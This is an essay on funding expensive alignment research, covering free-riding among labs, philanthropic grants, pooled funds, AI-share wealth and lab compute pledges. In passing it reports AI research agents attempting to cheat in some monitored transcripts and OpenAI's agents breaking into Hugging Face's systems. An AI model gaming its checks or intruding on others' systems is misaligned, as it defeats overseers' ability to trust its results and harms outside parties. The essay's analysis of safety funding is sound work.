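# Financing costly alignment research that neither labs nor philanthropy will fund

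## Why some alignment research has no natural funder

Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems reliably do what their developers and users intend, and how to detect when they do not. It includes training methods that make a model less likely to deceive its users, tests for deception before release, and theory about how people could supervise systems more capable than themselves. Much of this work is cheap by industry standards. A few researchers with a small model and a modest computing budget can do useful work, and AI companies, charities and some governments pay for it.

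Some alignment research is expensive because it needs either frontier-scale compute, comparable to what the leading AI companies use to train or study their strongest models, or steady funding for many years. Whoever pays for such work bears the whole cost and receives only a fraction of the benefit. Clean energy has a similar gap when someone must build the first full-size plant of a new kind, and governments, donors and investors have tried several ways to close it. The comparison has a large flaw, because most alignment research produces nothing that can be sold the way a power plant's electricity can.

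### What makes it expensive

Most alignment methods are applied after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a vast body of text. Some researchers want to intervene earlier. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes a method that adds synthetic data to the ordinary pretraining mix. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) compares different starting points for such changes. Under standard use, starting midway through training produced the safest model. That model had 1.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), which is tiny by current standards.

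To learn whether the result holds for the strongest models, somebody has to train one, and ideally a second without the change for comparison. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts estimates by the research organisation Epoch AI that put the most expensive training run to date at hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4 in 2023. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final runs behind released models. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. A safety programme that has to search for a method, and not just test one, would probably also spend most of its compute budget outside the final runs.

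Researchers can sometimes settle the matter on small models, but the results may not carry over to production models. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), nine copies of the company's model Claude worked on a stand-in for the problem of supervising smarter systems, in which a weak model teaches a stronger one. The score runs from 0, where the student ends up no better than its teacher, to 1, where the student performs as well as it possibly could. Two human researchers reached 0.23 in seven days, and the nine agents reached 0.97 after five more days. Anthropic then tried the agents' best method on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, and found no statistically significant improvement. The company tested only one idea with a simple scoring method, so the result doesn't show that such methods generally fail to transfer.

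Later results were better. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, had agents train ten faults, such as deception and flattery, out of small models, and the fixes still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Anthropic also had one Claude model repair an early version of a stronger one, Claude Opus 4.8. In 60 hours, the repairs closed 65 percent of the gap between the early version's safety score and a perfect one, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released. This is encouraging about cost, but the early version was an internal checkpoint, so no outside group could have run the test without Anthropic's help.

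These experiments are also small examples of a second costly kind of work, the large automated research programme. The first one cost about $18,000, or $22 per hour of agent work. Chen and colleagues put the cost of running an agent at roughly $4 an hour, not counting the chips on which it trains models, and paid their human researchers $150 an hour. At such prices, the expense comes from volume. A thousand agents working round the clock for a year at $22 an hour would cost about $193 million. That rate covers experiments on models of a few billion parameters, and larger models would raise it. Checking the agents' work would also raise it, and is necessary because a monitor found attempts to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 transcripts from the ten-fault study.

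Other alignment research may take a decade to pay off. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, reports that many experts doubt refinements of today's methods will suffice for much more capable systems, and want to rebuild AI on designs with mathematical guarantees. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* makes a related case for conceptual research that would matter even if the dominant methods stop working. This work need not cost an enormous amount each year, but it is hard to sustain the funding, especially if the funder expects very powerful AI within a few years, because a result in year ten then looks too late to matter. AI agents could do the work faster, but that would make the programme expensive.

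### Why each payer holds back

Economists call something a public good when it benefits people who did not pay for it, so each potential funder is tempted to wait for others to pay. In a hypothetical example, a research project costs $200 million and would be worth $60 million to each of five AI companies. Together they would gain $300 million, so the project is worth doing. The table shows each company's net gain or loss when the companies that pay split the cost equally.

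| Companies that pay | Cost to each payer | Net result for each payer | Net result for each company that waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $40 million | gains $20 million | (none waits) |
| 4 | $50 million | gains $10 million | gains $60 million |
| 3 | $67 million | loses $7 million | gains $60 million |
| 1 | $200 million | loses $140 million | gains $60 million |

Suppose an alignment project costs $200 million and is worth $60 million to each of five companies. No company will pay for it alone. Four could split the cost and each come out $10 million ahead, but every company would rather be the fifth, which gains $60 million without paying. If two hold out for that position, the project isn't funded and all five get nothing. A contract under which each company pays only if all the others do would solve this in theory, but each company alone knows what the research is worth to it and has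 a reason to name a low figure. The $300 million total also leaves out the benefit to everyone else. If the research makes a disaster less likely, most of the people it protects are not shareholders in any of the five companies.

The companies can afford this research, but it would take computing power they could use for other work. Anthropic's computing and infrastructure cost almost $10 billion between July and September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, so $200 million is about two days of that spending. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that divides its chips among capability research, safety research and customers, where a chip used for safety research neither earns money nor advances the company's next AI system. In an interview reported by Fortune (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, complained of "an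 incredible amount of commercial pressure", which the company's safety work makes harder to bear.

Trout adds two features of the research itself. Its fixed costs must be paid before anyone knows whether the idea works, and it produces knowledge, which is hard to keep from others. Denain and Wu make the same point about AI development in general, arguing that a rival that learns what works at the frontier could repeat it for a fraction of the original cost. Their data cover three companies and don't show how often this happens. Ordinary firms use secrecy to limit such copying. But secrecy defeats much of the purpose of research meant to prevent a catastrophe, since a company that solves the problem could still be harmed by a catastrophe caused by a rival that hasn't.

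Donors have limited budgets, even though they don't have rivals in this sense. A hypothetical foundation with $1 billion a year might consider the $200 million project, which has a 20 percent chance of success. The grant breaks even in expectation if success is worth $1 billion. If success is worth $3 billion, the expected return is three times the cost, and a donor who cares only about expected good should fund it. But there is an 80 percent chance that the foundation will spend a fifth of its annual budget and get only a negative result. Spreading the risk does not help much at this size. Five such projects with independent chances would use the whole year's budget, and there would still be about one chance in three that all of them fail.

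I would be wrong to treat this caution as universal.

 

Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder on track to commit over $1 billion to AI safety this year, says in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) that it wants to "bet big". It has approved $160 million for a single new research organisation, Resolution, which is close in proportion to the invented case. Of that, $108 million is a base, and the other $52 million depends on Resolution's hiring and its need for compute. The money will fund AI-assisted theory and small to medium experiments, with "no large training runs!", so even this grant stops short of frontier scale. Coefficient Giving names staff time, not money, as the main limit on what it can do.

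Governments usually pay for public goods, but for this research they lack staff, access to the models and political continuity. Resolution pays well above nonprofit and academic norms and still cannot match the equity that leading companies offer, and a ministry on civil-service pay would find it even harder to compete. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review for policymakers, notes that policymakers have limited information even about how developers test for emerging risks, and OpenAI concedes that work on frontier models with large compute is often difficult for outsiders. A ten-year programme would also have to survive ten budgets and several elections. Britain's AI Security Institute did set up an international fund for alignment research, the Alignment Project, but its typical grants run from £50,000 to £1 million, which is enough for a university team but not for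 one large training run.

### How much would be worth spending

No single payer has reason to fund enough of this research. The economist Charles Jones tried to estimate how much would be enough, using the methods that governments use to value road safety. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 a person. That is more than a year of American output per head (about $85,000).

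Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, builds this into a model with five main assumptions. There is a one-time 1 percent risk that AI kills everyone. It falls due after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of it. Devoting a full year's GDP to the task would remove half of that removable part. And future generations count for nothing, so the calculation is purely selfish. For modest amounts, the share of GDP worth spending each year is then roughly

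s ≈ W − 1/(ξT)

where W is what people would pay to remove the removable risk, in years of GDP, ξ is the effectiveness of spending and T is the number of years. With Jones's figures W is 0.6 and the second term is 0.2, which gives 40 percent of GDP. That is too large for the approximation to hold. The exact solution is 15.8 percent a year for ten years, and it brings the risk down from 1 percent to 0.67 percent.

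Nobody knows the right inputs, so Jones also ran the model 10 million times with values drawn from wide ranges. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent of GDP in 65 percent of the runs and zero in 33 percent. The zeros came from runs where the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it. With every other input at its starting value, a risk of 0.1 percent is low enough to make the best amount zero.

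The model's weak point is its estimate of how effective the research would be. No data exist on how much risk a billion dollars of alignment research removes, so the model assumes a range. Its spending also covers more than alignment research, because the risk includes people misusing AI to build weapons. Still, the model shows that a risk near 1 percent and moderately effective research are enough to justify a large budget without unusual ethical assumptions. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) reaches a similar order of magnitude, finding that society should be willing to give up at least 10 percent of consumption every year even at the low end of expert risk estimates. That figure assumes the spending would eliminate the risk entirely, which nobody can offer.

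Both calculations assume a single decision-maker acting for everyone, so free-riding cannot arise in them. Jones addresses this limitation at the end, describing the side effects of the companies' choices on everyone else as huge and asking whether a tax on AI chips should fund safety research.

### The commercial case for safety

A reasonable objection is that companies already have strong reasons to make their models safe, because customers dislike unsafe ones. Trout accepts much of this. A chatbot that invents a refund policy costs its owner money, and a company that stopped its models from inventing facts would win business from all its competitors. When failures are frequent and visible, competition leads companies to pay for safety.

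*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one AI provider and several competing firms that build on its system, such as travel agencies with a booking assistant. The provider first chooses how much to spend on safety. It then bargains with each firm over the fee, the firms add their own safety training, and finally they compete for customers. A safer system saves the firms money, so the provider can charge more for it, even if accidents don't damage its own reputation. But the firms keep part of this gain when they bargain. The provider may therefore spend less on safety than would be best for the industry as a whole, while competition generally drives the firms to spend more than would be best. The model covers only everyday errors, not catastrophic risks.

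That restriction also limits the commercial case. Companies do not lose customers over a rare disaster that has not happened yet, so they gain none by working to prevent it. Trout supports this with a survey of machine-learning experts, 70 percent of whom wanted safety research to have more priority. Fewer of them answered "much more" when the question's examples of such research included everyday faults such as biased decisions. The survey measures opinions rather than budgets, and Trout, who argues for compulsory insurance, works for an insurer of AI systems. However, the reasoning does not depend on the survey, and Schmidt Sciences, a funder with other interests, agrees with it. Its *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI* calls foundational safety science a global public good and says commercial incentives are weak where benefits are diffuse or distant.

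Capability spillover, the degree to which a piece of safety research also helps make AI systems more powerful, blurs the line between the two sorts of research. For example, training a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and a better product. High spillover gives a company a reason to pay for the research and a donor two reasons not to. The donor's money may speed up the technology whose risks it was meant to reduce, and it may lack additionality, meaning that the company would have done the work anyway. Low spillover reverses these incentives. The research most in need of outside money is therefore the research that companies find least useful, but an outsider may struggle to identify it because, as Gan observes, safety research is hard to tell from capability research.

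### The valley of death

Energy companies face a similar problem when a new technology leaves the laboratory. Somebody has to build a demonstration project, the first full-size plant, to show that the technology works and what it costs. Such a plant is too expensive for research grants and too risky for ordinary investors, and people in the field call this stage the valley of death. Hart (2018), in *Across the “Second Valley of Death”*, distinguishes it from an earlier valley between research and prototype, and argues that private investors are rational to avoid the later one. The whole industry learns from the first plant. If its owner must share the lessons, competitors benefit sooner and the owner has less reason to build, which is the position of the five companies in the example above.

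Public money brings its own difficulties, such as having to return to Congress for funding every year. Hart studied 53 American demonstration projects that began between 2009 and 2011, and credits part of their design to the 2009 stimulus law, which avoided this problem by providing the money once, with a closing date. A long alignment programme would need a similar arrangement.

Funders have used five main instruments to get energy projects across:

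- A grant pays part of a project's cost and asks for no repayment, usually on condition that the recipient covers the rest, known as the cost share.
- A loan guarantee is a promise by a third party, usually a government, to repay a lender if the borrower fails.
- A blended fund is one in which donors or governments accept worse terms so that commercial investors will join.
- An advance commitment is a binding promise to buy or subsidise a product that does not yet exist, if it meets a stated specification.
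- A failure-tolerant portfolio is a set of projects that a funder judges by their total result, expecting most to fail and stopping weak ones early.

Most alignment research produces nothing to sell, which limits how it can be financed. Even with a guarantee, a lender expects the borrower to repay the loan from sales, and the commercial investors in a blended fund expect their return from the same source. Without that income, a guarantee would simply be a delayed grant. An advance commitment can create a buyer where none exists, but only if someone can specify beforehand what would count as success. Grants and portfolios need no revenue, but they do need a funder who is content to receive only knowledge in return and to let everyone else have it too.

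## Who pays for alignment research in 2026 and what they leave out

Some funders accept knowledge as their only return, and their budgets are growing fast. Coefficient Giving, the largest of them, committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building (recruiting and training people for the field) in 2024. It committed $351 million in 2025 and expects to pass $1 billion in 2026, with $352 million in August alone. Philanthropy is therefore willing to pay for costly alignment research, but as far as published grants show, donors have not yet paid for frontier-scale compute.

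### Where the billion goes

A year's commitments are larger than a year's research spending because many grants run for several years. Coefficient Giving's staff recently recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to use AI models safely even if they are trying to cause harm. They also recommended $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which collects data on AI progress and is adding work on economics. Epoch AI's work isn't alignment research in the sense used here, so the amount that reaches alignment research is smaller than total commitments.

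Hazell (2026) explains in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* that a shortage of staff is the main limit on Coefficient Giving's spending. Besides reading proposals, grantmakers search for founders, design funding programmes and push applicants to plan on a larger scale. Hazell estimates that 30 to 60 people worldwide do this work full-time for AI safety. If together they direct $1 billion a year, each is responsible for $17 million to $33 million. During two and a half years at Coefficient Giving, Hazell regularly saw proposals that looked good enough wait too long, or fail, because nobody had time to assess them.

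Hazell made a rough guess at the headcount in 20 minutes, and wrote the essay to persuade readers to become grantmakers. The neglected proposals are better evidence because Hazell saw them first-hand, though on a team that covered governance and policy, not technical research. Hazell also argues that donors give more when they trust someone to find good projects. If so, outsiders can mistake a shortage of staff for a shortage of money.

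Coefficient Giving has tried to do more with its existing staff. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. In one case, it approved $10 million twelve days after the first conversation to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute that will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. It also urges grantees to ask for more, including bigger compute budgets. Even so, it expects to keep refusing many good proposals to concentrate on its most important bets, and hiring more grantmakers would not change that.

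### The grant to Resolution

Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant is $160 million to Resolution, which Geoffrey Irving leads. According to Resolution, the grant took six weeks from the first conversation to confirmation.

The last $52 million of the grant depends on hiring and computing needs, so Coefficient Giving can spend that money elsewhere if Resolution cannot find enough good researchers. The published conditions don't depend on research results, so Coefficient Giving could still pay the full amount if Resolution hires well but its ideas turn out to be wrong. Some energy funders, by contrast, use milestone rules to stop weak projects.

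Resolution plans to automate much of the work of alignment theory. It argues that AI systems can now make real progress on theory, and that researchers have more ways to check a theoretical result than to check a rising test score.

This plan needs no large training runs, and its budget could not have paid for one at frontier scale, since a single attempt to match the most expensive run so far would use up the entire grant. At Anthropic's rate of spending on computing and infrastructure, Coefficient Giving's whole $1 billion would last nine days. A donor of that size could pay for one frontier-scale run, but would have to give up a large part of its other work that year.

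Coefficient Giving is Resolution's only funder so far. Resolution plans to raise larger sums from several sources once it has shown that its methods work, and expects to need more compute then. Like energy start-ups at a similar stage, it has early funding to prove its methods but no commitment yet for the larger sums.

### The Alignment Project

A pooled fund lets several payers share a cost that none would bear alone. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research organisation, launched one in July 2025 with just over £15 million. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* lists the original partners, including the Canadian AI Safety Institute, Schmidt Sciences, Amazon Web Services, Anthropic and two British public research funders. OpenAI, Microsoft, Australia's AI safety institute and three other organisations joined later and helped bring the total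 to £27 million. OpenAI's share was £5.6 million ($7.5 million).

The first round drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. UK AISI shortlisted 101 of them and helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then assessed the full proposals, and 60 received funding. The average award was roughly £450,000. UK AISI usually caps awards at £1 million but allows more in some cases. Grantees can also get cloud computing and credits for commercial AI models. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* describes these resources as enabling experiments beyond typical academic reach.

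One of the 60 projects shows the limits of a grant of this size. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are working on a new optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters during training. With current optimisers, it is hard to predict which of many possible solutions a model will settle on. With theirs, the solutions follow a known probability distribution, which might let developers steer training towards safer outcomes. The project will test the method "at meaningful scale". If it works there, the next step is to test it on the strongest models, which would cost far more than £1 million.

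The Alignment Project offers some evidence that small projects are short of money. OpenAI says its gift increased the number of already vetted projects that could go ahead and didn't affect the selection process. Another 41 proposals were shortlisted but received nothing. Funding them all at the average award would have cost about £18 million. Reviewers presumably rejected some on merit, so the true shortfall is smaller, and a foundation of Coefficient Giving's size could find the money in a week or two.

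The fund has not become a steady source of support either, so a team that needs ten years of funding can't plan around it. UK AISI first said it would open applications for another round in the summer. It now says it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants.

Rival companies did pay into the same fund, so free-riding doesn't rule out all cooperation, but the sums were small. OpenAI's $7.5 million is about 0.15 percent of the $5 billion that Denain and Wu estimate it spent on research compute in 2024. A company can give that much for goodwill or a few new ideas without settling who should pay for a $200 million project. OpenAI also sees research that needs frontier models as work to do in-house, and it pays outsiders for exploratory work where companies have no special advantage.

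### The AI Safety Fund

An earlier fund, the AI Safety Fund, had even tighter limits. It was created by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Those companies and several donors, including Schmidt Sciences and the investor Jaan Tallinn, contributed a little over $10 million for independent research. The Meridian Institute, a separate organisation, administers the money. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* describes a first round for invited researchers who were developing ways to test models for dangerous capabilities and other risks. Later rounds were also to cover ways to reduce those risks.

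The fund pays only for research on model versions that companies have already deployed. This keeps the work relevant to products people use and probably makes the companies more comfortable. The restriction also excludes much of the research that is hardest for outsiders to do, such as comparing safety methods during pretraining, or repairing an early version of a model before release, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4.8.

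The Alignment Project is over three times as large and covers a much wider range of subjects, from economics to cryptography, but Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI and Schmidt Sciences support both. So far, pooling has raised modest amounts from a familiar group of funders and hasn't produced a fund that could pay for a large training run.

### The wealth held in AI shares

Much larger sums may be on the way, mostly as shares in OpenAI and Anthropic that their owners have set aside for charity or promised to give.

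| Source of money | Estimated size | Who decides how to spend it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | $220 billion (Ransohoff) or $130 billion (Olson) | The foundation |
| Pledges by Anthropic's seven co-founders | $112 billion at the price of the share offering (AsiaOne) | Each founder |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | About $70 billion at the same price | Anthropic's board, for now |
| Anthropic employees' charitable accounts | About $60 billion (Ransohoff) | Each employee |

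The OpenAI Foundation is a nonprofit that owns 26 percent of OpenAI. *The third wave of American philanthropy* (Ransohoff, 2026) values the company at $850 billion, which would make the stake worth about $221 billion. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) gives a lower figure of about $130 billion for the stake, which corresponds to a company worth $500 billion and probably rests on an older valuation. The foundation expects to invest at least $1 billion over a year in life sciences, jobs, community programmes and "AI resilience", its term for helping society cope as AI advances. Alignment research might fit under AI resilience, but so would many other things.

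Anthropic set up its Public Benefit Fund in October 2026. Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026), which compares the company's announcement with its filing for the share offering, reports that Anthropic contributed about 847 million shares, or 5 percent of the total. The board may add up to 2 percent more each time the share price rises 50 percent above the previous milestone and stays there for most of a 120-day trading period. With an offering price of $83, the first milestone is $124.50. The fund is a wholly owned subsidiary of Anthropic, and the board will decide how to use the shares until it approves other rules, so Anthropic still controls the money.

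Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) explains that the fund is for giving such as large donations to nonprofits or help for workers who lose out to AI, while work with both a public benefit and commercial value, including research on AI safety, stays inside the company. By that logic, alignment research with little commercial value would suit the fund well, since the company has the least reason to do it in-house. But safety research is not among the fund's announced purposes, and Anthropic hasn't said it will use the fund for such work.

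The most widely cited estimate of all this money comes from Nan Ransohoff, head of public goods at the payments company Stripe. It dates from May 2026, before the Public Benefit Fund existed, and adds up the other three sources. Anthropic was then worth $900 billion, so the founders' pledges came to about $90 billion. Ransohoff assumes that donors will want to spend 10 percent a year:

($220 billion + $90 billion + $60 billion) × 10% = $37 billion a year

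If both companies doubled in value and donors spent 15 percent, the total would be $111 billion, which Ransohoff rounds down to about $100 billion. The range of $37 billion to $100 billion therefore depends almost entirely on the two companies' share prices and a guess about what percentage donors would spend. It also covers every cause, from malaria to housing. Still, one percent of the lower estimate would give alignment research $370 million a year, slightly more than Coefficient Giving committed to AI safety in 2025.

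### Reasons to expect less

Wealthy people have often promised more than they gave. In Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, the Stanford political theorist Rob Reich points out that the rich gave only 1 to 1.5 percent a year during earlier waves of new wealth. This figure isn't directly comparable to Ransohoff's 10 percent, which applies to money already set aside for charity, but it suggests that little may be set aside in the first place. The OpenAI Foundation's first-year target of $1 billion is also less than 1 percent of its stake on either valuation.

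Reich also worries about donor-advised funds, accounts that give donors a tax deduction when they pay in and let them choose recipients later. The law sets no deadline for paying the money out. These accounts hold over $300 billion and pay out about a quarter of it each year, according to a commentary in Fortune (2026). Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, tells Reich that he thinks the real figure is about 20 percent, which he finds fairly reassuring because private foundations typically pay out 5 percent. Reich replies that averages hide the idle accounts. A rate of 20 percent could mean that one account in five paid out everything while the other four paid out nothing.

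Berger accepts the rough size of Ransohoff's estimate but thinks the range of possible outcomes is much wider than a single figure suggests. *Surfing the Third Wave of Philanthropy* (2026), from the donor adviser Geneva Global, is more doubtful and recalls earlier excitement over the Giving Pledge and donor-advised funds. Reich himself sees a case for a higher number, since people who expect AI to transform the world within a decade have a strong reason to spend their money before it does.

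Alignment research will also compete with other causes for donations. The Center for Global Development's *Putting the AI Windfall to Work* argues that donors could spend $50 billion a year effectively, for example on new vaccines for poor countries. Another commentary in Fortune (2026) notes that the 1.8 million nonprofits in the United States already use about $600 billion a year. Donors who want to spend quickly will find it easier in fields with thousands of established organisations than in alignment, which Hazell describes as short of people almost everywhere.

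### Lock-ups and a shared risk

Even generous donors may have to wait to give. When a company goes public, its insiders usually agree to a lock-up, a period during which they can't sell their shares, so that sudden heavy selling doesn't drive down the price. Many Anthropic employees can neither sell nor give away most of their shares until spring 2027, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026).

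MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) reports that current and former staff and other insiders, apart from the founders, could sell up to 315 million shares at the start of trading. Lock-ups on four more batches, of 303 million to 353 million shares each, end between 15 December and 2 February. A batch of 1.7 billion follows soon after the company reports its annual results, with more after later reports. Anthropic sold only 1.127 billion shares in the offering, so the supply of tradable shares could more than double by early February. Some holders will keep their shares, but each release may still lower the price just as donors become free to give.

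Donors saw the risk in the first days of trading. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50, well above the offering price, and closed at $88.30 on 20 November. That drop cut the value of the Public Benefit Fund's stake by almost $20 billion on paper, about twenty times what Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI safety this year. A donor can avoid such swings by selling shares and buying something safer, but not during a lock-up.

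Having several donors normally protects a research field, because one can step in when another runs short of money, but this fails if they all run short at once. Suppose five donors each have a 10 percent chance of losing most of their wealth. The chance that all five lose it is 1 in 100,000 if the losses are independent, but close to 1 in 10 if all five hold the same AI shares.

Alignment research is nearer to the second case than it looks. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Austin Chen (2026) suspects that Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune funds much of Coefficient Giving's work, are heavily exposed to AI. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, and AsiaOne reports that he and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved that stake into a nonprofit last year. Chen asked several people how likely the leading AI companies are to lose about 80 percent of their value within two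 years. One passed on Claude's estimate of 10 percent but would have guessed higher. These are opinions with no track record behind them, but an 80 percent fall would cut Ransohoff's $37 billion a year to about $7 billion, even if donors remained as willing to give.

One of Chen's commenters suggests that this may matter less than it seems, because safety funding would be worth less if AI had stalled. That holds for work on systems expected next year, but it is less convincing for a ten-year programme, which would lose its money in year three and might still be needed in year ten. In a crash, the companies would probably also cut their own safety budgets at the same time as donors pulled back.

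Funding also raises a problem of independence. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, describes how OpenAI called in Redwood Research to investigate after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Coefficient Giving funds Redwood. Stan argues that as more money for such investigators comes from AI shares, outside scrutiny of AI companies depends increasingly on their market value.

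### What is still unfunded

The gaps that remain have different causes, and extra donations would fix only some of them.

- Frontier-scale training runs for alignment research lack money. The evidence is in the terms of the grants: Resolution excludes such runs and the Alignment Project normally stops at £1 million. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in computing credits. A donor could have paid for a large run in private, but no published grant of this kind has come close.

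- Programmes of ten years or more lack money that anyone has promised for that long. This too rests on published terms. The Redwood grant covers two years and the Epoch AI grant three, and the Alignment Project has no second round planned for 2026. Funders may renew their grants, as Coefficient Giving has done for Epoch AI, but a researcher cannot count on it.

- Some small projects that passed a first review lack money. OpenAI's account of its gift supports this directly, although nobody has published how many of the 41 unsuccessful shortlisted proposals deserved funding.

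- Funders lack staff to find and assess projects. This is mainly the opinion of funders and former funders, backed by what Hazell saw at work. Coefficient Giving also believes that there are more promising projects than people to carry them out, which would make researchers scarce as well as grantmakers.

- Outside researchers lack access to unreleased models and to the companies' internal systems. The evidence here is fairly good. The AI Safety Fund's rules cover deployed models only. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four outside groups would evaluate its models and safeguards from a secure site within the company. Huo (2026), in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, reports that the pilot looks much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had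 promised. Even full access for evaluators would not give other researchers the right to retrain a model.

- The field lacks organisations that could spend large sums well. This is almost entirely funders' opinion. Peter Favaloro, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving when it was still called Open Philanthropy, was surprised at how few excellent technical projects were ready for funding. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind*, a call for people to found new AI safety initiatives, speaks of "critical, unsolved problems that no one owns". Resolution is an early test of whether a donor can create such an organisation by offering enough money at the start.

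## Computing power promised by the AI companies

Donors have not paid for frontier-scale compute, but the leading AI companies already have it. If a company set aside some of its chips for alignment research, nobody would need to raise money for a separate supply, and the researchers could work on unreleased models. OpenAI made the best-known promise of this kind in July 2023, when it pledged a fifth of its compute to research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people.

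### OpenAI's 20 percent

OpenAI created a team called Superalignment, led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and its head of alignment, Jan Leike, to solve the alignment problem within four years. It promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years".

The team lasted ten months, until Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024 and OpenAI moved the remaining members into other research groups. Leike wrote when he left that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Fortune reported later that month that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and had never given it close to 20 percent. Fortune's sources were anonymous, but Leike's public account is consistent with theirs.

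OpenAI told US senators that it had never meant the pledge for one team alone, and Altman wrote in August 2024 that the company was still committed to giving at least 20 percent of its computing resources to safety efforts "across the entire company". The wording allows this reading, since the pledge assigned the computing power to a problem rather than a team. But the announcement of the pledge described the new team's work as an addition to existing efforts to make products such as ChatGPT safer. If those efforts count towards the 20 percent, OpenAI could have met much of its target without paying for any new research.

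Nobody outside the company can settle the dispute, partly because the pledge gave no quantity. If OpenAI had secured 100,000 chips by July 2023, a generous reading would commit 20,000 of them to alignment for the full four years. A narrow reading would commit a fifth of one year's use, spread over four years, or 5,000 chips at a time. "Secured" is also unclear, because it could include chips ordered but not yet received. The promise also covered only compute secured "to date", so it would shrink as a share of OpenAI's compute as the company grew. If OpenAI's stock of chips doubled every year, it would reach 1.6 million by July 2027, and 20,000 chips would be 1.25 percent of that.

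OpenAI's pledge of computing power to its Superalignment team also had no schedule. OpenAI could have left nearly all of the delivery until the fourth year and still claimed to be on track when the team closed. No outside party could enforce the pledge, and because the team was part of OpenAI, its leaders could only complain or resign. By contrast, companies in Frontier Climate, which buys carbon removal in advance, sign legally binding contracts to buy from separate suppliers.

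A stronger promise from OpenAI would have stated the number of chip-hours and how many were due each year. It would also have required an outside auditor to check the usage records, and OpenAI to pay an independent research fund for any hours it failed to deliver.

### Anthropic's 6 percent

In the week of 13 to 20 July, safety research took about 6 percent of the compute that Anthropic used for AI research and development. This is the best current figure, and it comes from *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which the company published in September 2026.

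The method makes this a low estimate. The Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that Anthropic did not count work that improves both safety and capability, or the compute that runs its safety classifiers, which screen for misuse. The company added that safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model, so a share of compute is a poor measure of total effort.

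Safety accounted for about 12 percent of the compute used in AI-driven research, where Claude does most of the work. If that is right, safety research relied on AI agents about twice as heavily as Anthropic's research overall. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* instead describes the 12 percent as the share of all research compute that went to AI-driven work, but the Chinese report and a detailed Korean summary both support the first reading.

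Anthropic's 6 percent is a smaller share than OpenAI's 20, but it comes from a very large budget. If research and development took between half and three quarters of the almost $10 billion that Anthropic spent on computing between July and September, and the July week was typical, safety research used $300 million to $450 million of compute in the quarter. Over a year, that would exceed the $1 billion or so that Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI safety in 2026. Raising the share to 20 percent would add another $700 million to $1.05 billion each quarter. Small changes in how companies divide their chips could therefore matter more than anything donors have yet done, at least for work that needs frontier-scale compute.

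Outsiders cannot yet check the estimate. According to Park's (2026) Korean summary, *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개*, a check would require publishing the definitions of each category and rerunning the classifier that sorts the work, using a random sample. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor such figures from inside the company.

Comparing companies is harder still. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* tracks the share of publications about safety over time for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. An AI model estimates from each title the probability that the work is about safety, capability or something else. According to the analysis, DeepMind should not be compared directly with the other two, because listing a paper in an index is different from featuring a post on the company's front page. Counting titles is also a poor way to measure compute, since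 a theory paper and a report on a large training run each count once.

### Minimum shares and public accounts

Several proposals would replace voluntary promises with a fixed share of resources. In 2024 the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and co-authors called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. That share would pay for salaries as well as chips, and for a wider range of work than alignment research.

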